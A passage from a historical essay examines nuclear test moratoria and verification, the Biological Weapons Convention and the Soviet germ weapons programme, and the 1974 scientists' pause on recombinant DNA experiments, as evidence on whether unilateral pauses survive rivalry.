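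This was a rare natural experiment on the race argument. Its first premise, that the rival will continue, was false for nineteen months, and American officials knew it. They had other reasons for refusing to join, which Bidgood and Revill reconstruct from the archives:

- Many officials distrusted any moratorium without verification, because of 1961.
- Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had "finished their tests", so that a mutual halt would stop the Americans from catching up. Some officials believed that Moscow had carried out an unusually large number just before the moratorium began.
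- The United States was in the middle of modernising its nuclear forces, while the Soviet modernisation programme had slowed.
- Some suspected that the aim was to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a defence against missiles. A Soviet paper from 1986 suggests that they were at least partly right, since it describes how limits on testing could restrain American work on beam weapons.
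- Gorbachev told Reagan privately only a day before he told the world, which made the offer look like propaganda.

Better verification would have resolved only the first of these. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. On that view, even a perfectly verified mutual pause was unacceptable. The suspicion about timing was more reasonable, because a halt to testing freezes any lead one side has when it begins, and a country that has just finished a series of tests gives up less than one about to start.

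The moratorium allowed some monitoring that earlier Soviet governments would hardly have accepted. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismometers around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American seismologists were recording there by July. Their measurements helped show that the rock around Semipalatinsk carries seismic waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so American formulas based on Nevada had tended to overestimate the size of Soviet explosions.

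This mattered because a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons had stalled in the Senate over accusations of Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. In response to Gorbachev's announcement, Reagan had invited Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada. Moscow dismissed the offer as a distraction, but in 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

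Bidgood and Revill give the moratorium some of the credit, since it revived the subject and experts from the two governments began meeting in July 1986, while it was still in force. They also cite the political scientist Alan Collins, who thinks that Gorbachev's persistence despite American refusal began to reduce Western distrust. That seems plausible, but relations were improving for many other reasons, and it is hard to say how much the moratorium added. It failed to achieve its immediate aim of a joint halt, and the agreement that came out of the talks still allowed explosions ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

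### How testing stopped in the 1990s

The Soviet Union tested for the last time in October 1990. A year later Gorbachev declared another one-year moratorium as part of his reply to President George H. W. Bush's cuts in nuclear weapons. France suspended its tests in April 1992. That autumn Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on the American programme, which President Clinton extended. This also stopped British testing, because Britain used the Nevada site.

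These moratoria survived two open challenges. China tested in October 1993 while the other four powers were refraining, and Clinton kept the American moratorium in place. In June 1995 President Chirac announced that France would resume testing for a final series, which consisted of six tests and ended in January 1996. People protested across the Pacific, but no other country resumed testing in response. Chirac probably helped prevent that by setting a limit on the tests and promising that France would then sign a permanent ban.

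China stopped last, in July 1996. Its designers needed the extra time to perfect a warhead light enough for a road-mobile missile, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*. France had also wanted data for the computer models that would replace testing. The moratorium therefore looks shallow at the start, in Downs and colleagues' sense, since both countries gave up testing when they needed it least. The moratorium has become more demanding with time. China now has a much larger arsenal than in 1996, and its designers have only 45 past tests to draw on, compared with 715 for the Soviet Union and more than a thousand for the United States.

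The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996, was meant to turn these declarations into law. It bans every nuclear explosion, however small. But it takes effect only when 44 named countries have all ratified it, and nine have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. As of early December 2026 the record of the countries that have openly tested was as follows:

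| State | Last acknowledged test | Position on the 1996 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | October 1990 | Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 |
| United Kingdom | November 1991 | Ratified |
| United States | September 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| France | January 1996 | Ratified |
| China | July 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| India | May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | Not signed |
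| North Korea | September 2017 | Not signed |

The nine missing ratifications are those of Russia, the three states that never signed the treaty, and five that signed but have not ratified it: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States. Elsewhere the treaty has nearly universal support. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported that a 179th country had ratified it shortly before the treaty's thirtieth anniversary.

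India, Pakistan and North Korea broke no moratorium of their own when they tested, so their tests show that not every country had promised to stop, but are little evidence of whether such promises last. India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 May. Pakistan could have tested earlier but had held back, so this is one of the clearest cases on record of a country testing because its rival had. Both then declared moratoria and have kept them. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. It announced a halt in 2018 and said in 2020 that it no longer felt bound by that commitment, but it has not tested since.

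### How the monitoring network works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect, but it has produced a working verification system. The organisation set up to run it, the CTBTO (2026), had 307 of a planned 337 facilities in operation in February 2026. Seismic stations record waves travelling through the ground, underwater microphones pick up explosions at sea, and infrasound stations detect sound in the atmosphere too low for people to hear. Other stations collect radioactive particles and gases from the air, which can prove that an explosion was nuclear.

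Seismologists tell an underground explosion from an earthquake partly by the shape of the signal. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions and produces mainly compressional waves, which arrive first. An earthquake slides blocks of rock past one another and usually produces stronger shear waves, which arrive later. The distinction becomes unreliable when the signal is weak and only one or two stations record it.

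The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere in the world. That is roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and the network detected all six North Korean tests, according to an earlier CTBTO statement (2026). It can detect smaller explosions at former test sites, because analysts can compare a new signal with old ones from the same rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an estimate by two experts at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, that such comparisons could reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less.

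Decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in an underground cavity, makes the explosion look smaller. In the best result on record, a cavity in a salt dome reduced the apparent size by a factor of 70. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, also cited by Liang, put the factor at only 20 to 40 in other rock. A 300-ton explosion in a granite cavity would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. That is far below the network's worldwide detection threshold, but it might be detectable at a familiar site. The country hiding the test could not be sure how well its cavity would work, so it would take a risk each time.

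The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, which could settle some disputes about faint signals, but no state can request one until the treaty is in force.

### The accusations against Russia and China

Since 2019, American officials have accused Russia of conducting very small nuclear tests. The State Department first said that Russia had "probably" conducted nuclear weapons-related tests between 1995 and 2018, then added that it did not know how many, "if any", had involved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* quotes both statements and notes that many experts doubted them. According to the association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, the department's 2021 report stated more firmly that Russian experiments had "created nuclear yield". Russia denies the charge, and the US government has published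 no measurements that would let outsiders check it.

The case against China is more specific. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. He added that China had been preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty, and it came more than five and a half years after the alleged test. China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

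The CTBTO first said that it had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which the country's ambassador in Vienna cited this as a refutation of the American claim. On 17 February the CTBTO added that it had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, which it placed about 60 kilometres from each other in the region of Lop Nur, China's old test site. Both were far below the level of a 500-tonne explosion. The organisation could not determine their cause, so it neither confirmed nor ruled out the American claim.

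Other evidence is just as thin:

- NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found a faint signal at the right time. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as in an explosion, but an earthquake seen from a single good station can look the same. According to Liang, the institute could neither confirm nor refute the charge.
- Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared satellite images of one group of tunnels from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change. Lop Nur is large, and China could have used another part of it.
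- No other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation by 17 February, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

The United States may know more from intelligence it hasn't released, but the public evidence shows only that something small shook the ground in the region. The geology is also in dispute. Rodgers and Bermudez think the salt lake at Lop Nur suits decoupling, while Liang points out that China's known tests there were in granite and other rock, where decoupling works less well.

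Part of the dispute is over what counts as a nuclear test. A panel of experts advising the CTBTO stressed that all signatories understand the treaty to forbid any yield (CTBTO, 2019). But the treaty contains no technical definition of a nuclear explosion, and it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether an experiment stayed just below a self-sustaining chain reaction or went just above it. According to the Hoover Institution, Russia and China say they are observing moratoria but do not specify what they count as a test.

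If the American accusation is true, China broke its moratorium and its rivals took years to say so. China's gain would depend on the size of the explosion. By the National Academies' estimates, a hydronuclear experiment is useful mainly for checking safety and some simple designs. Tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a country improve its warheads and prove more compact ones, which would be worth more to China than to countries with long test records. Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest two explanations that are more innocent, that China was learning how to detect other countries' hidden tests, or that a safety experiment released nuclear energy by accident. None of these possibilities would let China change the balance of power before its rivals could plausibly respond. A state that wanted to develop large new weapons with confidence would still need explosions that the network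 can detect.

### The threat to resume

Officials in Trump's first administration had already discussed a test in 2020 as a way to pressure Russia and China in arms control talks, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026). In November 2023 President Putin withdrew Russia's ratification of the treaty, so Russia, like the United States, was now a signatory that had not ratified it. Russia said it would test only if the United States did.

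On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that, because of other countries' testing programmes, the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Three days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department runs the weapons laboratories, said the planned tests were "non-critical explosions", which involve no nuclear explosion (Arms Control Association, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*, 2025). On 5 November, six days after Trump's ambiguous announcement, Putin responded by telling his officials to draft proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests.

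The US government has not cleared up the ambiguity. AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, indicated that the president had meant what he said and that the country was ready for low-yield tests. At a Senate hearing in May, Wright would not rule out an explosive test and said the decision was the president's. A senator had just told the hearing that the heads of the weapons laboratories had certified for 25 consecutive years that they had no technical need for one, according to a report republished by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

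As of early December 2026, no country had openly carried out a nuclear test since North Korea did in 2017. The United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026. The explosion was meant to improve the detection of decoupled tests, according to NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads.

Contrary to the usual race argument, competition with rivals gives the United States a reason to keep its moratorium on nuclear tests. Experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and use their tests to catch up. Rodgers and Bermudez reach the same conclusion, because the United States has the most test data and the best computer models and so has the least to learn from new explosions. Even if China and Russia are cheating on a small scale, the United States may be better off tolerating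 it than starting a round of full-scale tests. This argument assumes that any hidden tests stay small and that American warheads remain reliable without explosions, as the laboratories have so far certified.

Cleobury reports that many people want the five main nuclear powers to renew their moratoria together and promise not to be the first to resume testing. The Soviet Union made almost exactly that promise in 1959 and broke it two years later, so the promise alone would offer little protection. Visits to one another's test sites would help more with the low-yield dispute, because instruments close to a tunnel can detect explosions far too small for a distant network to pick up. Rodgers and Bermudez propose such visits for the Russian, Chinese and American sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration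 was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

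## The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

A germ weapons programme is much easier to hide than a nuclear test, because a plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such programmes but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it, then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. American officials began to suspect a violation around 1980, but no senior insider confirmed it until 1989, and Moscow did not admit it until 1992.

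### The American renunciation of 1969

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence, such as immunisation. He hoped other nations would follow, but this unilateral pause did not depend on them and had no end date. In February 1970 he extended it to toxins, which are poisons made by living things.

Bidgood and Revill show that military doubts did much to bring about the decision. The President's Science Advisory Committee found that germ weapons acted slowly, were unreliable in the field and deteriorated in storage. The United States also had a far more dependable deterrent in its nuclear arsenal. Other countries might find germ weapons more useful, and the CIA had warned in 1964 that even many less developed ones could acquire some biological or chemical weapons. The United States therefore had good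 reason to discourage a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did.

Nixon also had political reasons to give up germ weapons. American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn protests at home and abroad, and renouncing germ weapons relieved some of the pressure while preserving the chemical arsenal, which officials valued more. Nixon treated the question as military and political rather than ethical, and in private he was dismissive of the treaty that followed.

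The promise was fairly shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because the United States gave up something it thought it could do without. But it was not empty, because the government destroyed an existing arsenal, and large field trials had made the army much more confident that the weapons would work. The stocks included the germs that cause anthrax, tularaemia and Q fever, a virus that causes brain inflammation, and fungi for ruining wheat and rice crops. Destruction began in 1971, in full view of the press, and the government converted the weapons facilities to other work. The Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit one of them.

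The United States complied almost fully, but in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA officers had kept about eleven grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons because it expected chemical weapons to be harder to ban. The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty covering both, then changed its position in 1971. The two superpowers took over the negotiation and weakened the British text, which had included a ban on weapons research and a procedure for investigating alleged attacks. Bidgood and Revill suggest that both governments saw the treaty partly as a step towards the nuclear arms talks, which mattered more to them.

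The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, make, store or acquire germs or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease, justifies both the kind and the amount. They also promise never to make weapons for spreading them, and to destroy any banned germs, toxins or weapons they already have or divert them to peaceful uses.

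The legal test is therefore purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, so an inspector who found it would still have to work out what it was for. The later treaty on chemical weapons has a permanent inspectorate, but the Biological Weapons Convention only lets a suspicious party complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, only Russia has ever used that procedure, in 2022, over a debunked story about germ weapons in Ukraine.

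### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, and it expanded the work after signing the convention. In 1973 and 1974, before the convention took effect, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that was its main means of breaking the treaty. Biopreparat made real vaccines and medicines and used them as cover for weapons research.

Estimates of the programme's workforce range from about 25,000 to more than 60,000 people. Some cover only Biopreparat, while others include the military institutes and several ministries. Many of these people worked at least partly on legitimate products. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, estimated over 30,000 for Biopreparat and about 60,000 for the whole programme. Its scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg, and tried to engineer antibiotic-resistant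 strains.

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) gives the estimated capacity of a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan as 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. The estimate is of what the plant could have made in a mobilisation for war, so it is weak evidence of how much the Soviet Union had stored. American officials learned the full extent of the plant only when a team visited in 1995, after Kazakhstan became independent.

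### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg. In October a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident, and by early 1980 the story had reached major Western papers, with estimates of about a thousand dead. American intelligence analysts went back to satellite images from spring 1979 and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military biology site in the city. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

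The Soviet story survived for more than a decade, partly because it was reasonable. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on germ weapons, to examine its evidence, and he was sceptical. American officials were also accusing Soviet allies of using a fungal poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that proved unsubstantiated. In 1988, after Soviet doctors had presented autopsy data in the United States, Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible".

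Meselson changed his mind after investigating in Sverdlovsk, where his team arrived in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the epidemic from gravestones, notes on 42 autopsies, interviews with relatives and survivors, and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They removed from the list three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors.

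The team then mapped where the victims had probably spent their days in the first week of April. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 people, and 60 of these had lived, worked or trained in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five men from other districts had attended army reserve classes there, which began on Monday 2 April. Between that day and 4 April, when the first recorded victim fell ill, the wind had blown along the strip only on the Monday. Farther out, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, the most distant 50 kilometres from the compound. Contaminated meat would be unlikely to produce a pattern of cases that matched the wind direction.

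This was very strong evidence that the spores had come from Compound 19, but it did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Officials at the site said they had been developing a vaccine, which the treaty allows. Meselson's team estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that defensive research could explain. American intelligence analysts thought that pounds must have escaped, and Alibek said the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale. He told PBS Frontline that the leak began when workers forgot to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

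### Defectors, an admission and the end of the inspections

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a programme that was by then some fifteen years old and far larger than Western governments had suspected. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. Debunking Denialism's blog post *Science Resources* (2018) describes inspectors in this period as mostly meeting cleaned-up facilities and official denials. The joint team still left convinced that the programme was offensive, because their hosts couldn't hide the scale of the buildings or explain some of the test chambers.

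Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation privately to President George H. W. Bush in February 1992, and in May he told an interviewer that he had said, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush." Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. By his account, the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, had asked for the production facilities there to be scrapped after the accident, but the work had moved to another region. In April 1992 Yeltsin decreed that Russia would obey the convention. Alibek left for the United States later that year. Because he had helped to run the whole organisation, he gave American officials a fuller account than Pasechnik could.

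In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, starting with non-military ones. Western teams visited several former Biopreparat facilities, and Russian teams visited plants in Britain and the United States, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s because the three governments could not agree on terms for visiting military sites, which mattered most.

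Russian officials also went back on part of the admission. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior officer in the defence ministry's directorate for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, again denied that Compound 19 had caused the outbreak. He said his own computer analysis pointed to sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute.

### Why the Soviet Union cheated

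Many Soviet officials believed that the United States was cheating too. Alibek, the second-in-command of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed it himself until December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons programme. If his account is accurate, he had spent years preparing to compete with a programme that Nixon had closed in 1969.

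The Soviet Union was following the race argument, but the first premise, that its rival was building the weapon, was false. Soviet planners knew that the Americans could make germ weapons, since they had done so for decades, and apparently concluded that they were still making them. Truman's advisers had also inferred intention from ability when they recommended the hydrogen bomb, though they happened to be right about Soviet intentions.

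American openness did little to correct the mistake. Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers could read in the press about the destruction of the American stocks. But a Russian scholar whom Bidgood and Revill quote at second hand thought that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances "regardless of what the US did to 'prove it'". Some Russian authors still maintain that the American work continued. The lack of inspections hurt both sides, because the Americans had no routine way to catch Soviet violations or convincingly show that they had stopped their own work.

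American intelligence may have made this worse. In *Cassidy's Run* (2000) the journalist David Wise described how the FBI used a double agent to feed the Soviet Union false information about nerve gas, hoping its scientists would waste money on fruitless research. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and arms control negotiator, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that a similar operation had suggested to Moscow that the United States was keeping a secret germ weapons programme. If he is right, the operation undermined a promise that others in the American government were trying to make credible. But the Soviet files that might show whether anyone acted on the false reports are closed, so the reports' influence on the decision is unknown.

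Fear of the Americans only partly explains why the Soviet programme became much larger than the American one had ever been. Soviet scientists had their own reasons to expand it. Stalin's government had suppressed genetics for years, Soviet biology was still far behind, and weapons money could rebuild it. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that the new biology had military uses, as Leitenberg and Zilinskas relate in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). German physicists had used a similar argument to keep their wartime uranium research going.

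The programme also continued after orders to end it. Yeltsin complained that his own experts had done everything they could to keep the truth from him, and that he had found two test sites still operating. A government in that position might sincerely promise to stop and still be in violation, and a rival would find it hard to tell this from deliberate deceit. The programme's persistence also makes it doubtful that a more convincing American renunciation would have been enough to end it. Such a renunciation would have removed one justification for the programme, but not the institutes and careers that depended on it.

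### What the violation cost the countries that complied

The United States lost very little by stopping its biological weapons programme, even though the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own for about twenty years. This seems to be the race argument's best case, since anyone who predicted in 1969 that the Soviet Union would carry on would have been right. But there is no sign that the Soviet programme won Moscow a concession or changed the balance of power. Secret weapons are of little use for threatening anyone, because a government has to reveal the violation to make the threat, and American nuclear forces would have deterred Moscow from using them in any case.

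An American offensive programme would not have offered much more protection. Vaccines, antibiotics and detectors protect people against germs, and Nixon's decision allowed work on all of them. Not knowing which diseases Soviet scientists were working on harmed the United States more than giving up its own weapons did, because with that knowledge it could have prepared better defences. The United States was also somewhat lucky, since the Soviet weapons might have killed enormous numbers of people in a major war. The outcome of the Cold War doesn't show how a country would fare if its rival were secretly developing a decisive technology.

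Most other countries appear to have complied. The treaty had 189 parties in December 2025, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Besides the Soviet Union, the best-documented violators are South Africa, which ran a secret programme in the 1980s and early 1990s, and Iraq. Iraq had signed but not ratified the treaty when it built its weapons, which UN inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The great majority of parties have faced no serious accusation, but many never had the means or the desire to make germ weapons, so their clean record is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them.

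### The accusations against Russia, North Korea, China and Iran

In its compliance report of April 2025, which covers 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) accused two countries of violating the convention and raised concerns about two more:

| Country | American finding | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme, in violation of the treaty | Absorbed the Soviet programme without dismantling it; renovating a former Soviet virus weapons centre at Sergiyev Posad |
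| North Korea | Has an offensive programme, in violation of the treaty | Able to produce and genetically engineer weapons agents; has submitted no declaration since 1990 |
| China | Concerns about compliance | Military research on toxins; never disclosed a programme that the United States dates from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s |
| Iran | Concerns about compliance | Research at military-linked institutions that could serve weapons; incomplete declarations |

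The public version gives little direct evidence for the two firm findings. On Russia it relies mainly on history, secrecy and building work that "could support" an offensive programme. Military sites from the Soviet programme are still closed to outsiders, and a Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about that programme. There is good reason for suspicion, since the Soviet Union hid an offensive programme at the same sites, but a country with a purely defensive programme might also renovate a virus laboratory and keep foreigners out.

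The American record on such accusations is mixed. Officials were right about Sverdlovsk, though they underestimated the programme behind it. They were wrong about yellow rain, and wrong again in 2003 when they told the UN that Iraq had mobile germ factories. A 2005 compliance report named six countries, according to Arms Control Today. Two of them, Cuba and Syria, are not among the biological cases in the 2025 report.

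Since 1987 the parties have exchanged information every year about their laboratories and defensive research. More than 110 of them submitted a declaration in 2024, up from earlier years. But no party has to prove that its declaration is true, and Russia regularly reports that it has "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research. Dozens of countries that nobody suspects of cheating fail to submit a declaration, so a missing one is not strong evidence of cheating.

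### The attempts to add verification

Yeltsin's admission and the discoveries in Iraq persuaded many governments that the convention needed inspectors. From 1995 their diplomats negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations from relevant facilities, routine visits to some of them and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. That December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks collapsed.

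The objection had some force, since a government can clean a laboratory before visitors arrive. But inspections that catch only some violations still make a large programme riskier to run, and Western experts learned a good deal from the 1991 visits even though the laboratories had been cleaned. The worry about exposure was partly that inspectors would ask awkward questions. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive research. A Russian inspector who came across it might well have doubted that its purpose was defensive.

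The parties did not resume formal discussion of verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group failed to agree on a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). By August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had also agreed on almost all of a list of possible subjects for future discussions of verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process might implode without an agreement in December.

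The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that artificial intelligence and biotechnology were making germ weapons easier to develop, and that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Adopting the draft, 54 years after the convention opened for signature, would give governments an agreed list of verification questions to discuss but would still leave them without a way to check compliance.

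## Gene splicing and edited embryos, two pauses called by scientists

In July 1974, while the Soviet Union was secretly setting up Biopreparat, eleven American scientists asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with genes, and as far as anyone knows, all of them did. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to make a baby from a gene-edited embryo, and within three years a Chinese scientist had done so. Neither group could inspect laboratories or punish anyone, so both depended on scientists' restraint, funders and the disapproval of colleagues.

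### The letter of July 1974

In gene splicing, or recombinant DNA technology, researchers use enzymes to cut DNA from different organisms and then join the pieces. They usually put the joined DNA into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group also considered putting the result into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned to object, and that autumn Berg postponed the E. coli part of the work, as Fredrickson relates in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). By 1974 a new method had made splicing much easier, and other scientists were asking for plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.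 Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked" by these requests.

Berg and ten colleagues responded with a letter to the journal Science. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), they asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with those combinations already existed in nature.
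- **Type 2:** joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

They asked colleagues only to weigh carefully a third kind of experiment, which joined animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. They also asked for an international meeting early in 1975 and for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research.

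### Asilomar and the American guidelines

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people attended, about 60 of them from twelve other countries, along with reporters who had agreed to publish nothing until it was over. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, argued for "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning an overwhelming majority agreed with Brenner that "the pause is over" and that work should resume with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had also signed the letter.

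The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for the laboratories the agency funded. Full guidelines, issued on 23 June 1976, matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and prohibited some experiments. Donald Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, issued them before completing an environmental review. He explained in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists" and that some communities were threatening to ban the research themselves.

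The guidelines were not law and did not bind private companies, although companies generally followed them. The NIH relaxed them in January 1979, after infection experts had concluded that the usual laboratory strain of E. coli was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

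### Did everyone observe the pause?

Berg also wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed". The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* repeats the phrase, and Vermeer's 2024 study for the research organisation RAND, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, quotes it from another article by Berg. These three sources are not independent, and Berg had organised the pause himself. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for an American bioethics commission, makes the more careful claim that no violations are known.

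Nobody had the job of looking for violations. The NIH committee did not meet until the pause was over, and scientists did not have to register their experiments. There is still some good evidence that people complied. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, told colleagues around the world that he would stop type 1 experiments he was already doing. Johnson, a scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly, recalled in *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) that industry stopped too, with work in his own organisation halted until after Asilomar. The bitter arguments at the conference over when and how to resume would make little sense if the participants had been ignoring the pause.

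Scientists also had a motive to reveal their own violations, since they earn credit by publishing first. But someone could have done a forbidden experiment in the autumn of 1974 and published it a year later without saying when the work began. Soviet military laboratories did not publish such work. Soviet weapons scientists later tried to engineer antibiotic-resistant germs, which is close to what type 1 covered. Soviet biology was probably too far behind in 1974 for them to have broken the pause, but no outsider could have checked.

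Three cases under the later guidelines show how such breaches came to light. In January 1977 the NIH committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but the agency's director had not yet certified it. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, misunderstood the difference between approval and certification and used the plasmid to clone the rat gene for insulin. Cook-Deegan calls the violation inadvertent, though Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was not certified. That was almost a month before he confirmed that the experiment had worked. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with a certified plasmid.

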